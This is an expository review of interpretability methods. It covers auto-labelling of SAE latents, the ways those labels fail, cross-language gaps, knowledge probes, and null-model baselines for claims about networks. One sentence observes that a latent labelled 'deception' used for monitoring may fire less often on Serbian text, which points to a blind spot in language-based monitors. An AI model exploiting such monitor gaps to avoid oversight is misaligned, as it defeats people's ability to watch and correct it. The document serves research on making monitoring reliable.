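A large SAE dictionary has too many latents for people to read through, so software labels most of them. The method dates from 2023, when Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Researchers now label SAE latents in much the same way, and the results are on Neuronpedia, a public directory.

### How software writes and scores a label

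The software runs the network over a large body of text and records where each latent is active. It then picks excerpts for each latent, usually those with the highest activations, and prompts a language model to describe in a phrase what they have in common.

To score the label, a second language model reads it alongside new excerpts and predicts where the latent is active. In the original version, called simulation, the model predicts the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes two versions that need less compute. In detection, the model predicts only whether the latent is active anywhere in an excerpt, and in fuzzing, whether it is active on a highlighted word.

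A reader can draw several conclusions from a latent's label, and each needs its own evidence, even if the label scores well. If a latent is labelled "plural nouns", the label should at least fit the excerpts it came from. A reader will probably also assume that the latent is active on all plural nouns and on nothing else. Some readers will go further and assume that it is the only latent for plural nouns, or that the network would stop treating nouns as plural if someone switched the latent off.

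### One neuron, several patterns

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tried to name neurons by hand in BERT, an early language model. They gave the model sentences from four collections and read the ten that most activated a given neuron in the last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events such as the Battle of Britain. In a sample of novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

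Someone with only one of these collections could have confidently given the neuron a label that failed on the other two. The neurons in the study showed 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections, so neuron 221 was not unusual.

The team also tested directions chosen at random. Two people read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or a random selection. Both readers found a pattern in the top examples for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, but in only 14% of the randomly selected sets. A shared theme among the top examples is therefore not evidence that a neuron has a special role.

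Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how the activation vectors are arranged. Sentences with similar content lie close together, so the few farthest along any direction are often neighbours and have something in common. The four collections also occupy different parts of the space, so the sentences farthest along a given direction differ from one collection to another.

Some directions did keep the same meaning across all four collections. For about 2% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily in every collection as the neuron's activation increased. Chance would produce such a trend in 1.7% of pairs in a single collection, but almost never in all four.

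### What the top examples leave out

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked whether neurons were active on everything their GPT-4 labels described and on nothing else. They sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% with the best scores. For each neuron, they had a language model write sentences containing things that fit the label, and they collected other text on which the neuron was active.

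Only 64% of the things that fit a neuron's label activated it, and only 50% of the things that activated it fit the label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

These labels had all scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Huang and colleagues explain that a wrong label can score this well because the score came from just ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001", so half of what the label covers is wrong. If one excerpt in 10,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is about 0.05%, so the mistake will almost never affect the score.

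Vague wording makes a label's coverage hard to test. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to". The wording "mentions of pizza and related food items" is similarly vague, because it may or may not include pasta. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous cases out of their tests and suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in English.

A label is also supposed to hold at every strength of activation. Paulo and Belrose gave a language model five excerpts that all activated the same latent, four strongly and one weakly, and asked for the odd one out. The model was right 51% of the time, against 20% by chance, so weak activations often occur on text that is visibly different from the text behind strong ones. With four weak excerpts and one strong one, the model did no better than chance. This counts against the explanation that the latents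 track a matter of degree, such as how angry a text is, because the model should then have been able to pick out the strong excerpt too.

Some labels for SAE latents are also wrong. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe its own latents, using Neuronpedia labels as the correct answers. Another model graded the descriptions against labels that Llama had not seen in training. The team examined 100 descriptions with the lowest grade and attributed 43.5% to a poor original label and about 27% to the trained model. The rest were due to grading mistakes or latents that are active too rarely to describe well. One latent responded to phrases like "rather than" and "not". Its Neuronpedia label was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes", while the trained model correctly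 described comparisons and contrasts.

The 43.5% comes only from cases where the two descriptions disagreed completely, so it is not the share of bad labels on Neuronpedia. In a broader simulation test on 1,550 latents, a model's guesses from the Neuronpedia labels had an average correlation of 0.43 with the true activations. Guesses from the trained model's descriptions did slightly better, at 0.45, even though that model had learned from Neuronpedia's labels.

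### 101 latents called "plural nouns"

Even an accurate label may fit many latents. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier study. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", appeared 101 times.

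McCann measures the resulting ambiguity in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Picking out one of 722 equally likely latents takes $\log_2 722 = 9.50$ bits. If $c_a$ latents share label $a$, someone who reads that label still needs $\log_2 c_a$ bits to know which one it is. The average over all $N$ latents is

$$\sum_a \frac{c_a}{N}\log_2 c_a = 2.85 \text{ bits.}$$

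The labels therefore provide 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed to identify a latent, or 70%. The remaining uncertainty is about the same as in a choice between seven latents. A label used only once identifies its latent exactly, while "plural nouns" leaves 6.66 bits of uncertainty and accounts for about a third of the total.

These figures come from a single reused collection whose 15 most common labels all concern the number or gender of nouns, pronouns and verbs, so repeats are more likely than in a random sample of latents. McCann also pools two models and many layers, although an analyst normally knows which model and layer a latent belongs to. The 101 "plural nouns" latents come from 18 places in the two models, an average of between five and six per place. The counts are also slightly puzzling, since the stated totals for the two models, 470 and 277, add up to 747.

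Other details suggest that repeated labels are a real problem, and perhaps a larger one than the calculation shows. Ten latents labelled "she" all come from one place in one model, so knowing the layer doesn't help to tell them apart. The calculation also treats "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different labels, although few readers could say how the latents differ. McCann expects labels written by software to repeat even more often, but did not measure this.

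The usual scores cannot reveal the problem because they examine one latent at a time. If two latents respond to plural nouns, the label "plural nouns" will score well for both. McCann proposes a discrimination score instead:

1. For the latent in question, find the other latents that are active on the most similar set of texts.
2. For each of these neighbours, collect pairs of texts, one that activates only the original latent and one that activates only the neighbour.
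3. Give a language model the original latent's label and ask which text in each pair it fits better.

A score of 0.5 means the label does not help tell the latent from its neighbours. Suppose one latent responds to plural nouns in algebra texts and its neighbour to plural nouns in novels. Given the label "plural nouns", the model would choose between them at chance, but "plural nouns in algebra" would let it choose correctly. The people who labelled the collection had recorded details like this for some of the 101 in separate notes, with phrases such as "algebra contexts" and "scientific contexts".

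McCann did not run the test, which would need about 32 times as many queries per latent as a single detection score. Another proposal needs fewer queries. It divides each label's detection score by the number of latents that share the label, but anyone could evade that penalty by rewording the label slightly.

How much a repeated label matters depends on how it is used. Someone searching for latents related to plurals will want to find all 101. The repetition may also reflect a fact about the network, such as a property that it carries through many layers. But repetition is a problem when a researcher reports that a model uses "the plural noun feature" for some task, because the claim could refer to any of the 101.

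### The same meaning in Serbian

A label like "political leaders" mentions no language, so a reader will naturally assume it applies in every language. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this assumption with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert text from one alphabet to the other without loss, so the two versions of a sentence differ only in their letters.

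Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian through Gemma-3-27B. Karne tested latents that were active at the end of both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, and whose Neuronpedia labels described subject matter. If such a latent tracks the meaning, it should also be active on other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often these latents were inactive on those versions.

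| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original wording | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents failed to activate on the Serbian sentences about four times as often as on the reworded English ones. One latent labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. The latents missed a version more often the rarer it probably is in training data. Around 40–45% of web pages are in English, 6–7% are in Russian, and under 0.3% are in Serbian, mostly in the Latin alphabet.

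The fourfold difference is probably too high as a general estimate. Karne selected latents because they were active on English and Russian, which lowers the miss rates in those languages, so Karne treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. The comparison between the two alphabets does not have this problem. Karne also checked only the last token of each sentence, so a latent that was active earlier in the Serbian version would count as a miss. In some cases, a more general latent may have been active instead.

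The results were almost the same when Karne included latents whose labels did not describe subject matter. The misses therefore come from the latents, and a better-worded label could only warn people about them. Without a warning, someone monitoring a model through a latent labelled "deception" would have no reason to suspect that it works less well in Serbian.

### What a label implies about interventions

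Most labels describe the text that activates a latent or neuron, which may not match its effect on the output. To test this effect, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and patched selected neurons, replacing their activations with those from the same prompt about the year 2000. If those neurons represent the year, the model should output 2001.

Choosing neurons by their GPT-4 labels worked about as well as choosing them at random on most tasks, and only labels about numbers did better. This may be partly because concepts are spread over many neurons, since no single neuron changed the answer on any task. But the labels were also a poor guide to which neurons matter, since neurons chosen because their activations closely matched the relevant words had much larger effects.

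Labels can describe effects, as some in the collection that McCann studied do, such as "promotes plural verbs". Liu and Deng's lists of the words that a latent's weights promote could also describe effects.

### A direction called "knowledge"

Sometimes researchers choose a name first and then look for a direction to fit it. In 2023, Burns and colleagues published a method for finding what a language model knows without telling it any correct answers. It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No", and trains a probe $p$ on their activations to make this quantity small:

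$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term is zero if one of the probabilities is 0, which rules out a 50–50 split. Burns and colleagues expected a model's knowledge, and few other properties, to meet both conditions.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies both conditions perfectly, so the conditions cannot be used to distinguish knowledge from other properties. For any property $h$, such as having an even number of letters, let $h=1$ if the question has it and $h=0$ if not. If $p(x^+)=h$ and $p(x^-)=1-h$, the probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms vanish.

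The proof does not establish which property a probe will find in practice, so the team tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. On ordinary prompts, the method separated positive from negative reviews well. The team then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Many of the probes now detected which of the two words was present, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance.

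A more natural test than random words gave a similar result. When the prompts included a randomly assigned opinion from a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, and nearly half of the probes still learned her opinion on the questions those views affected.

Simpler methods gave much the same results, including one that takes the first principal component of the differences between paired activation vectors. This suggests that all the methods were finding whatever varied most. The review's sentiment was still visible in the PCA plots, where it formed smaller groups inside the two large clusters for Alice's opinion. Lampinen and colleagues similarly found a hard feature obscured by an easy one.

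On the ordinary prompts, the correct answer happened to be the most prominent property, so good results on those prompts could not show that "knowledge" was the right label. Farquhar and colleagues expect more advanced methods to face a similar difficulty, because a model that simulates a character's beliefs may represent them much as it represents its own knowledge.

### Possible remedies

One remedy is to give each latent several descriptions. Karne mentions PRISM, a labelling system that does this for latents with more than one meaning. PRISM would suit a case like neuron 221, as long as the text it draws on includes songs, dates and pockets. But a long list of descriptions can fit almost any set of activations, so each description needs a separate test.

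Contrasting examples help with labels that are too broad. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the labelling model ten phrases that activated a latent and ten that did not, all chosen at random. But random inactive phrases are easy to distinguish from activating ones. To correct the label "the years 2000 and 2001", the model would have to see a text with "2001" on which the neuron is inactive, and a random sample will almost never include one. McCann's procedure would supply better contrasts, because it looks for texts that activate a similar latent but not the one being labelled. Karne suggests drawing the examples from several languages.

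Researchers can also test whether a latent responds to something people can recognize without using its label. Paulo and Belrose tried this themselves on 56 latents from a small model. For each latent, they read five excerpts, four that activated it and one that did not, and tried to pick out the one that did not. They were right 65% of the time, against 20% by chance. They scored over 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on about one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores put the latents in nearly the same order, so software could run this test on a large scale.

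Intruder tests don't use a label, so a badly written one can't cause a poor result. They show that a latent follows a recognizable pattern, but anyone who wants to discuss the pattern still has to describe it. The intruders also came from texts that activate other latents and were not chosen as near misses, so a reader could spot them with only a rough idea of what the latent responds to.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (*SAEVerbalizer*, 2026) instead trained a language model to write a label from the latent's direction alone, without example texts. They object that ordinary labels describe what the examples have in common, which may differ from what the latent represents. With equal amounts of training, their largest model agreed with well-supported Neuronpedia labels for 49% of latents at layer 16 and 20% at layer 53. But they trained it on labels derived from top examples, so it may have learned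 the same flaws. They chose the training labels carefully and acknowledge that agreement with existing labels does not prove a new one correct.

All of these methods use existing words, which Hewitt and colleagues consider part of the problem. They suggest writing the sentiment neuron's concept as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine". In their view, a good new word is specific enough to be informative, general enough to be worth reusing, and close enough to what people already understand for them to learn. Unlike a latent's index number, it could also combine with other words in a sentence.

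In a first demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vectors for those words. One word let them control the length of responses, and another made the responses more varied. Both words convey human concepts to the model, while a feature's label has to convey the model's concepts to people. A third word comes closer to this, since it stands for what the model treats as a good response. A new word avoids giving a false impression, but as with McDermott's G0034, people learn nothing from it until someone has studied how the thing it names behaves.

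### Using labels to search text

Labels have been most useful where people can check the result without relying on the label. Jiang and colleagues ran collections of text through Llama 3.3 70B, recorded which of about 61,500 labelled latents were active in each document, and compared the frequencies across collections. They found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. Comparing the collections directly with a language model cost two to eight times as much and revealed smaller differences.

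The team's labels also revealed an oddity in the training data for the model Tülu 3. Latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts tended to occur with a latent for "hope" in the answers. The team read the texts and found that many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then wrote new prompts and confirmed that Tülu 3 had learned to use the phrase, sometimes in answers to programming questions too.

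This kind of work can tolerate many of the faults described above. If two latents share a label, the team can use either one to find the right documents. If a label is wrong, someone will notice the mistake when reading the text. Even so, when Jiang and colleagues compared models, they took the precaution of writing new labels for the 200 latents that differed most and having a language model check each proposed difference against the responses.

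Their searches worked best on text similar to the text used to produce the labels, as the experiments on BERT and Serbian would suggest. When the team relabelled all the latents using a different mixture of text, searches improved on collections that resembled that mixture.

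## Null models: what chance and geometry produce on their own

A null model is a system or dataset that lacks the structure a researcher claims to have found. The researcher runs the same analysis on the null model and the real network, and only the difference between the two results counts as evidence. The random walks that produce arches in PCA plots are one example.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, revised 2026) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Some places in the salmon's brain seemed to predict the emotional situations. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

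The paper proposes a test for claims about networks. Suppose a probe reads a property from a trained model, and a researcher trains the same kind of probe on $B$ copies of the model with random weights. If $b$ of these probes do at least as well as the original one, then

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

If the trained model were no different from the copies, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ models, so a small $p$ would be unlikely. The smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048, with twenty copies and 1/101, or 0.0099, with a hundred.

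### Which null for which claim

Randomizing a network's weights is only one way to build a null model. Each null model keeps some properties of the real system and destroys others, so a result stronger than the null model's rules out only the explanation that the kept properties are enough to produce it.

| Null | What it keeps | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Architecture and input text | The architecture and the text produce the pattern without training |
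| Random weights, trained word vectors | Also the word vectors | The word vectors already contain the pattern |
| Shuffled labels | Activations | The method finds the pattern under any labelling |
| Made-up categories | Activations and method | Any set of words gives the pattern |
| Random rotation | All distances and angles | The pattern would look the same along any set of axes |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Architecture and early training | The pattern was there before later training |
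| Random data with the same covariance | Means, variances and correlations | The pattern follows from these alone |

A probe can beat a shuffled-label baseline without detecting the category it is meant to find. If animal names are rarer or longer than most words, for example, the probe can pick them out by frequency or length. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) controls for this when probing a small Pythia model for categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. It uses comparison words that match the category words in frequency, length and several other surface properties, and it trains another probe on those properties alone.

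A shuffle can also rule out less than it seems to. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) recovers a concept's parent category with linear maps that are right 74–84% of the time in four models. Pairing each test concept with a different parent lowered the accuracy to 0.7–1.8%, which rules out maps that simply favour common parents. But this low accuracy does not estimate what chance would achieve, because every shuffled parent is wrong, so a map that is right 84% of the time can score at most 16% on the shuffled pairs.

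Random rotations test claims about individual coordinates. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) studies embeddings whose first few coordinates also work as a shorter embedding. A measure based on these shorter embeddings identified the more general concept in 69% of parent–child pairs. But a coordinate-by-coordinate test of whether one concept contains another did no better on the original axes than on randomly rotated ones. The paper concludes that this containment structure comes from its trained probe.

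### Whitening and perpendicular concepts

A dispute over Gemma-2B shows how much conclusions can depend on the choice of null model. Park et al. studied the vectors that Gemma-2B uses to score each possible next token. They estimated a concept vector $\ell$ for each of 593 WordNet noun categories from the vectors of the words in that category.

Their theory starts from what such a vector should do. Adding $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ to a text's vector should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. The effect on the difference between two tokens' scores is the inner product of $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ with the difference between their vectors, so this inner product must be zero for a mammal and a bird. Park et al. derive from this that

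$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp \ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{bird}} \quad\text{and}\quad \ell_{\text{animal}} \perp \ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}.$$

"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" proves that if a model can assign any probabilities to a set of categories, their vectors form a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. In Gemma, the cosines between parent vectors and the differences between child and parent vectors were close to zero, as predicted.

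These angles are measurements in whitened coordinates. If $\gamma(y)$ is the vector for token $y$, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of all the token vectors, the whitened vector is

$$g(y) = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,(\gamma(y)-\mu).$$

Whitening rescales each principal component to variance 1. In the two-unit layer with values ±3 and ±1, both units then have values ±1. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8, become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

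*Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) notes that whitening gives any dataset an average vector of zero, a covariance equal to the identity matrix, and an average squared length equal to the number of dimensions. Less obviously, whitening can also narrow the spread of lengths. For 5,000 random points in 768 dimensions, the lengths should have a standard deviation of 0.707, but whitening with the sample's own covariance reduces this to 0.649. A researcher who compared real embeddings with the 0.707 figure could mistake the reduction for a property of the embeddings. The paper instead compares them with random data that has the same covariance and goes through the same steps, so that such effects cancel.

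*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that whitening amounts to choosing an inner product. Park et al. chose theirs to make independently variable concepts perpendicular. When they subtracted the mean without whitening, the cosines were no longer close to zero, so their result is about Gemma under one inner product.

### Emotions, nonsense and bleggs

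Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that the orthogonality and simplex results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They ran Park et al.'s code on lists of emotion words and on nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The plots again seemed to show perpendicular vectors and simplices. Plots made with random token vectors in place of Gemma's seemed to show the same patterns.

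A six-token example explains how this can happen. In six dimensions, whitening can make the vectors of six tokens, $a$ to $f$, perpendicular and equally long. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be "bleggs", and let $a$ alone be a "lant" and $b$ alone a "nant". If a category's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, and each token vector has length 1, then

$$\ell_{\text{blegg}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{lant}}-\ell_{\text{blegg}}) = \tfrac13-\tfrac13 = 0, \qquad \ell_{\text{blegg}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{lant}}-\ell_{\text{nant}}) = \tfrac13-\tfrac13 = 0.$$

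Golechha and colleagues add the token vectors instead of averaging them, which makes the left-hand product 1 − 3 = −2. Park et al.'s rule for the length of a concept vector gives the average, so the example works with that correction. The same relations hold however the six tokens are sorted into categories, so they are not evidence that a category has a meaning.

Gemma has 256,000 token vectors in 2,048 dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular. But the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or about 0.022, so unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular.

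This near-perpendicularity alone does not produce Park et al.'s main result. If the parent and child vectors were unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between $\ell_{\text{child}}-\ell_{\text{parent}}$ and $\ell_{\text{parent}}$ would be $-1/\sqrt2$, about −0.71. The bleggs pass the test because every lant is also a blegg, so the child's token contributes to the parent's vector.

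The objection to the simplex result is harder to answer. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and up to 2,049 random points in 2,048 dimensions will form a simplex, so finding one gives almost no information about the categories.

The size of the simplex may still be informative. In the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, an earlier version of the critique, a reader suspected that word lists written by ChatGPT were not random, and drew tokens from Gemma's vocabulary instead. These also formed simplices, but their corners lay closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. This would be expected if animal words have something in common, because similar vectors have a longer average. The average of 100 vectors of length 1 has length 0.10 if they are perpendicular, and 0.46 if each pair has a cosine of 0.2.

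### Park's reply and the new controls

Kiho Park, the first author, replied that the critics' plot of joy and sadness could not support their claim because they had drawn it without estimating a vector for joy. Using the critics' word lists, Park found that the vectors for sadness and joy were not perpendicular. Their cosine was 0.22, about ten times the standard deviation for random directions.

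The vectors for "sad" and "joy" were not opposite either, though Golechha and colleagues thought they should be in a sensible geometry. They report that Park's team argued by email that the vectors need not point in opposite directions, because some texts should make both "sad" and "joy" more likely. Golechha's team remained worried about what this means for steering a model from one emotion to the other.

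Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the revised paper has several. In one, the team replaced each parent with a randomly chosen category, and the cosines were far from zero, as the calculation above predicts for unrelated vectors.

The team also shuffled the token vectors, so that "dog" might receive the vector for "sandwich". This destroys the meaning but keeps each child category's words a subset of its parent's. The cosines stayed close to zero, as they did for bleggs. To remove the effect of this overlap, the team then estimated each category's vector from its own random 70% of words. The shuffled vectors now gave cosines of around −0.2, while the real ones still gave cosines near zero.

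A calculation with plain averages explains the −0.2. When the parent and child have separate samples, some of the child's words are left out of the parent's vector. For perpendicular token vectors, the expected cosine is about −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.19 if it has three times as many. The vectors of real animal words share a large common component, so different samples have similar averages and the sampling matters much less.

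The new controls are therefore good evidence that WordNet categories correspond to something in Gemma's token vectors. A separate check supports this, because words left out of the estimation had the predicted projection onto their category's vector, and the effect disappeared after shuffling.

The evidence for exact orthogonality is weaker. If a parent's vector is the average of its words' vectors, and its children divide those words between them, the differences between the children's vectors and the parent's must average to zero when weighted by the number of words in each child, and so must the inner products of those differences with the parent's vector. Only the scatter around zero could have been evidence against the theory. Park et al. estimate their vectors by a more elaborate method, but describe the result as similar to an average.

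Their steering results have a related problem. They restate the geometry more than they test it, because the reported score changes are inner products between the estimated concept vector and the token vectors. Adding the plant-to-animal vector raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average, while the change for reptile words relative to mammal words averaged only −0.06. But that second change had a standard deviation of 1.2 across word pairs, so many individual pairs did shift.

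### A null that includes word statistics

Shuffling removes all meaning from the token vectors, so a difference between the real and shuffled vectors does not show which kind of meaning produces the geometry. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used a more demanding comparison. They assumed only that two words occur together less often the farther apart they are in WordNet, and worked out what geometry would follow.

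A four-word example shows the main result. Suppose flower and tree have co-occurrence $s$, as do bird and fish, while each plant–animal pair has co-occurrence $c$ and the matrix has 1s on its diagonal. The vector (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates plants from animals, is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $1+s-2c$. The vector (1, −1, 0, 0), which separates flower from tree, has eigenvalue $1-s$. The broad split has the larger eigenvalue whenever $s>c$, so it comes first in a PCA, followed by the finer splits.

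Nava and Wyart found this order in word embeddings and in Gemma's token vectors, across many small trees sampled from WordNet. Both sets of vectors matched the theory much better than shuffled versions did. They then applied Park et al.'s test to vectors built only from the assumed co-occurrence. The difference between a child's vector and its parent's was again nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector, but when the parents were shuffled, the cosines were far from zero.

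The criticism therefore doesn't refute the hierarchy in Gemma's token vectors, which Nava and Wyart call "real and robust". There is less support for the claim that it reflects a special way of handling hierarchies, because ordinary word statistics predict much the same picture. Gemma may still use the geometry, as Nava and Wyart acknowledge.

### Film reviews in a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT with random weights. Although the network had learned nothing, several principal components correlated ($p<0.05$) with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

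Testing 200 components at this threshold should produce about ten correlations by chance, and the paper notes that a standard correction would remove them. The probe can succeed because a random network still gives each word its own fixed vector, so the average over a sentence preserves some information about which words it contains. From examples, the probe can learn that "awful" tends to occur in negative reviews.

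The paper separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the sample, the random seed or an uncorrected number of tests.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when an analyst describes a ring with a single direction.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** for example, a researcher shows that a probe can read a property and reports that the network computes it.

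The film-review demonstration suffers from both estimation error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. Ordinary statistics can deal with the estimation error, and null models can deal with much of the mismatch.

Larger experiments compared pretrained models with 100 randomized copies each. Probes for sentiment on 1,000 sentences beat guessing at every layer of pretrained BERT, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies.

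The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is available from the words themselves and remains after passing through random layers, as the grouping of handwritten digits did in Rauber and colleagues' untrained network. The pattern may still be real when a random network matches the result, but the match shows that training was not needed to make it readable.

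A finer comparison keeps the trained word vectors and randomizes only the layers above them. The paper repeated an experiment in which probes predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Adding random layers reduced this to 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random copies. If the later layers had been compared only with guessing, they would have appeared to supply geographic information that was mostly in the word vectors already.

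### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized copies of them. Some copies kept the trained word vectors, while others had random values throughout. As a control, they also gave every token in the trained model a new random vector each time it occurred, which destroys all consistent information about words.

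A language model labeled 100 latents sampled from each sparse autoencoder (SAE), and the labels were scored by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In many settings, the SAEs also reconstructed the activations of both versions about equally well. An average label score therefore can't show that an SAE has found something the network learned.

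Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and randomized models when they measured how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if the latents became more abstract. In the randomized models it stayed low, so most latents responded to one or a few tokens. A label such as "the word 'however'" can be entirely accurate for such a latent, so it scores well.

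Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from most passages, and that random layers largely preserve that sparsity. They illustrate this with three sparse features squeezed into two dimensions and passed through a small random network. If so, the SAE correctly describes what a random network does, and the mistake is to attribute the result to training.

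Other comparisons were more favorable to SAEs. Bricken and colleagues had found that label scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for randomized versions of their small models. In a study of chess transformers, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way words are.

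### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE. One baseline fixed the dictionary directions at their random starting values and trained only the weights that determine when each latent is active. Another fixed those weights and trained the directions. In a "soft-frozen" baseline, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

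| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading concepts from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If high scores on these measures showed that an SAE had found the network's features, the fully trained SAE should have scored much higher than the baselines. But the soft-frozen baseline is less random than it sounds, because its dictionary still has plenty of room to learn. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting value. In Gemma 2 2B, whose layers have 2,304 dimensions, a cosine of 0.6 is almost 29 standard deviations above the average for two random directions.

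Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average. When some features were much more common than others, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type recovered only 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining 67% of the variance.

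This was a hard test because the typical interference from 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions is about 0.45 times a feature's own strength, whereas for 160 active features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions it would be about 0.26. But TopK's near-perfect result shows that the features could be recovered, so the other SAEs' good reconstructions were a poor guide to whether they had found them.

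### Several explanations for the same data

A null model can show that a method reports findings where there is nothing to find, but it cannot be used to choose between explanations that fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers this non-identifiability the deepest of the four problems and traces it to two sources.

Underspecification mainly affects probes, SAEs and other methods that look for patterns without intervening. Suppose 300 activation vectors in 4,096 dimensions are linearly independent. A linear regression can then fit any 300 target values exactly, and its weights can still vary in 3,796 dimensions without changing the fit, so many different directions fit the data equally well. The usual remedy is to restrict the solutions, for instance by penalizing large weights.

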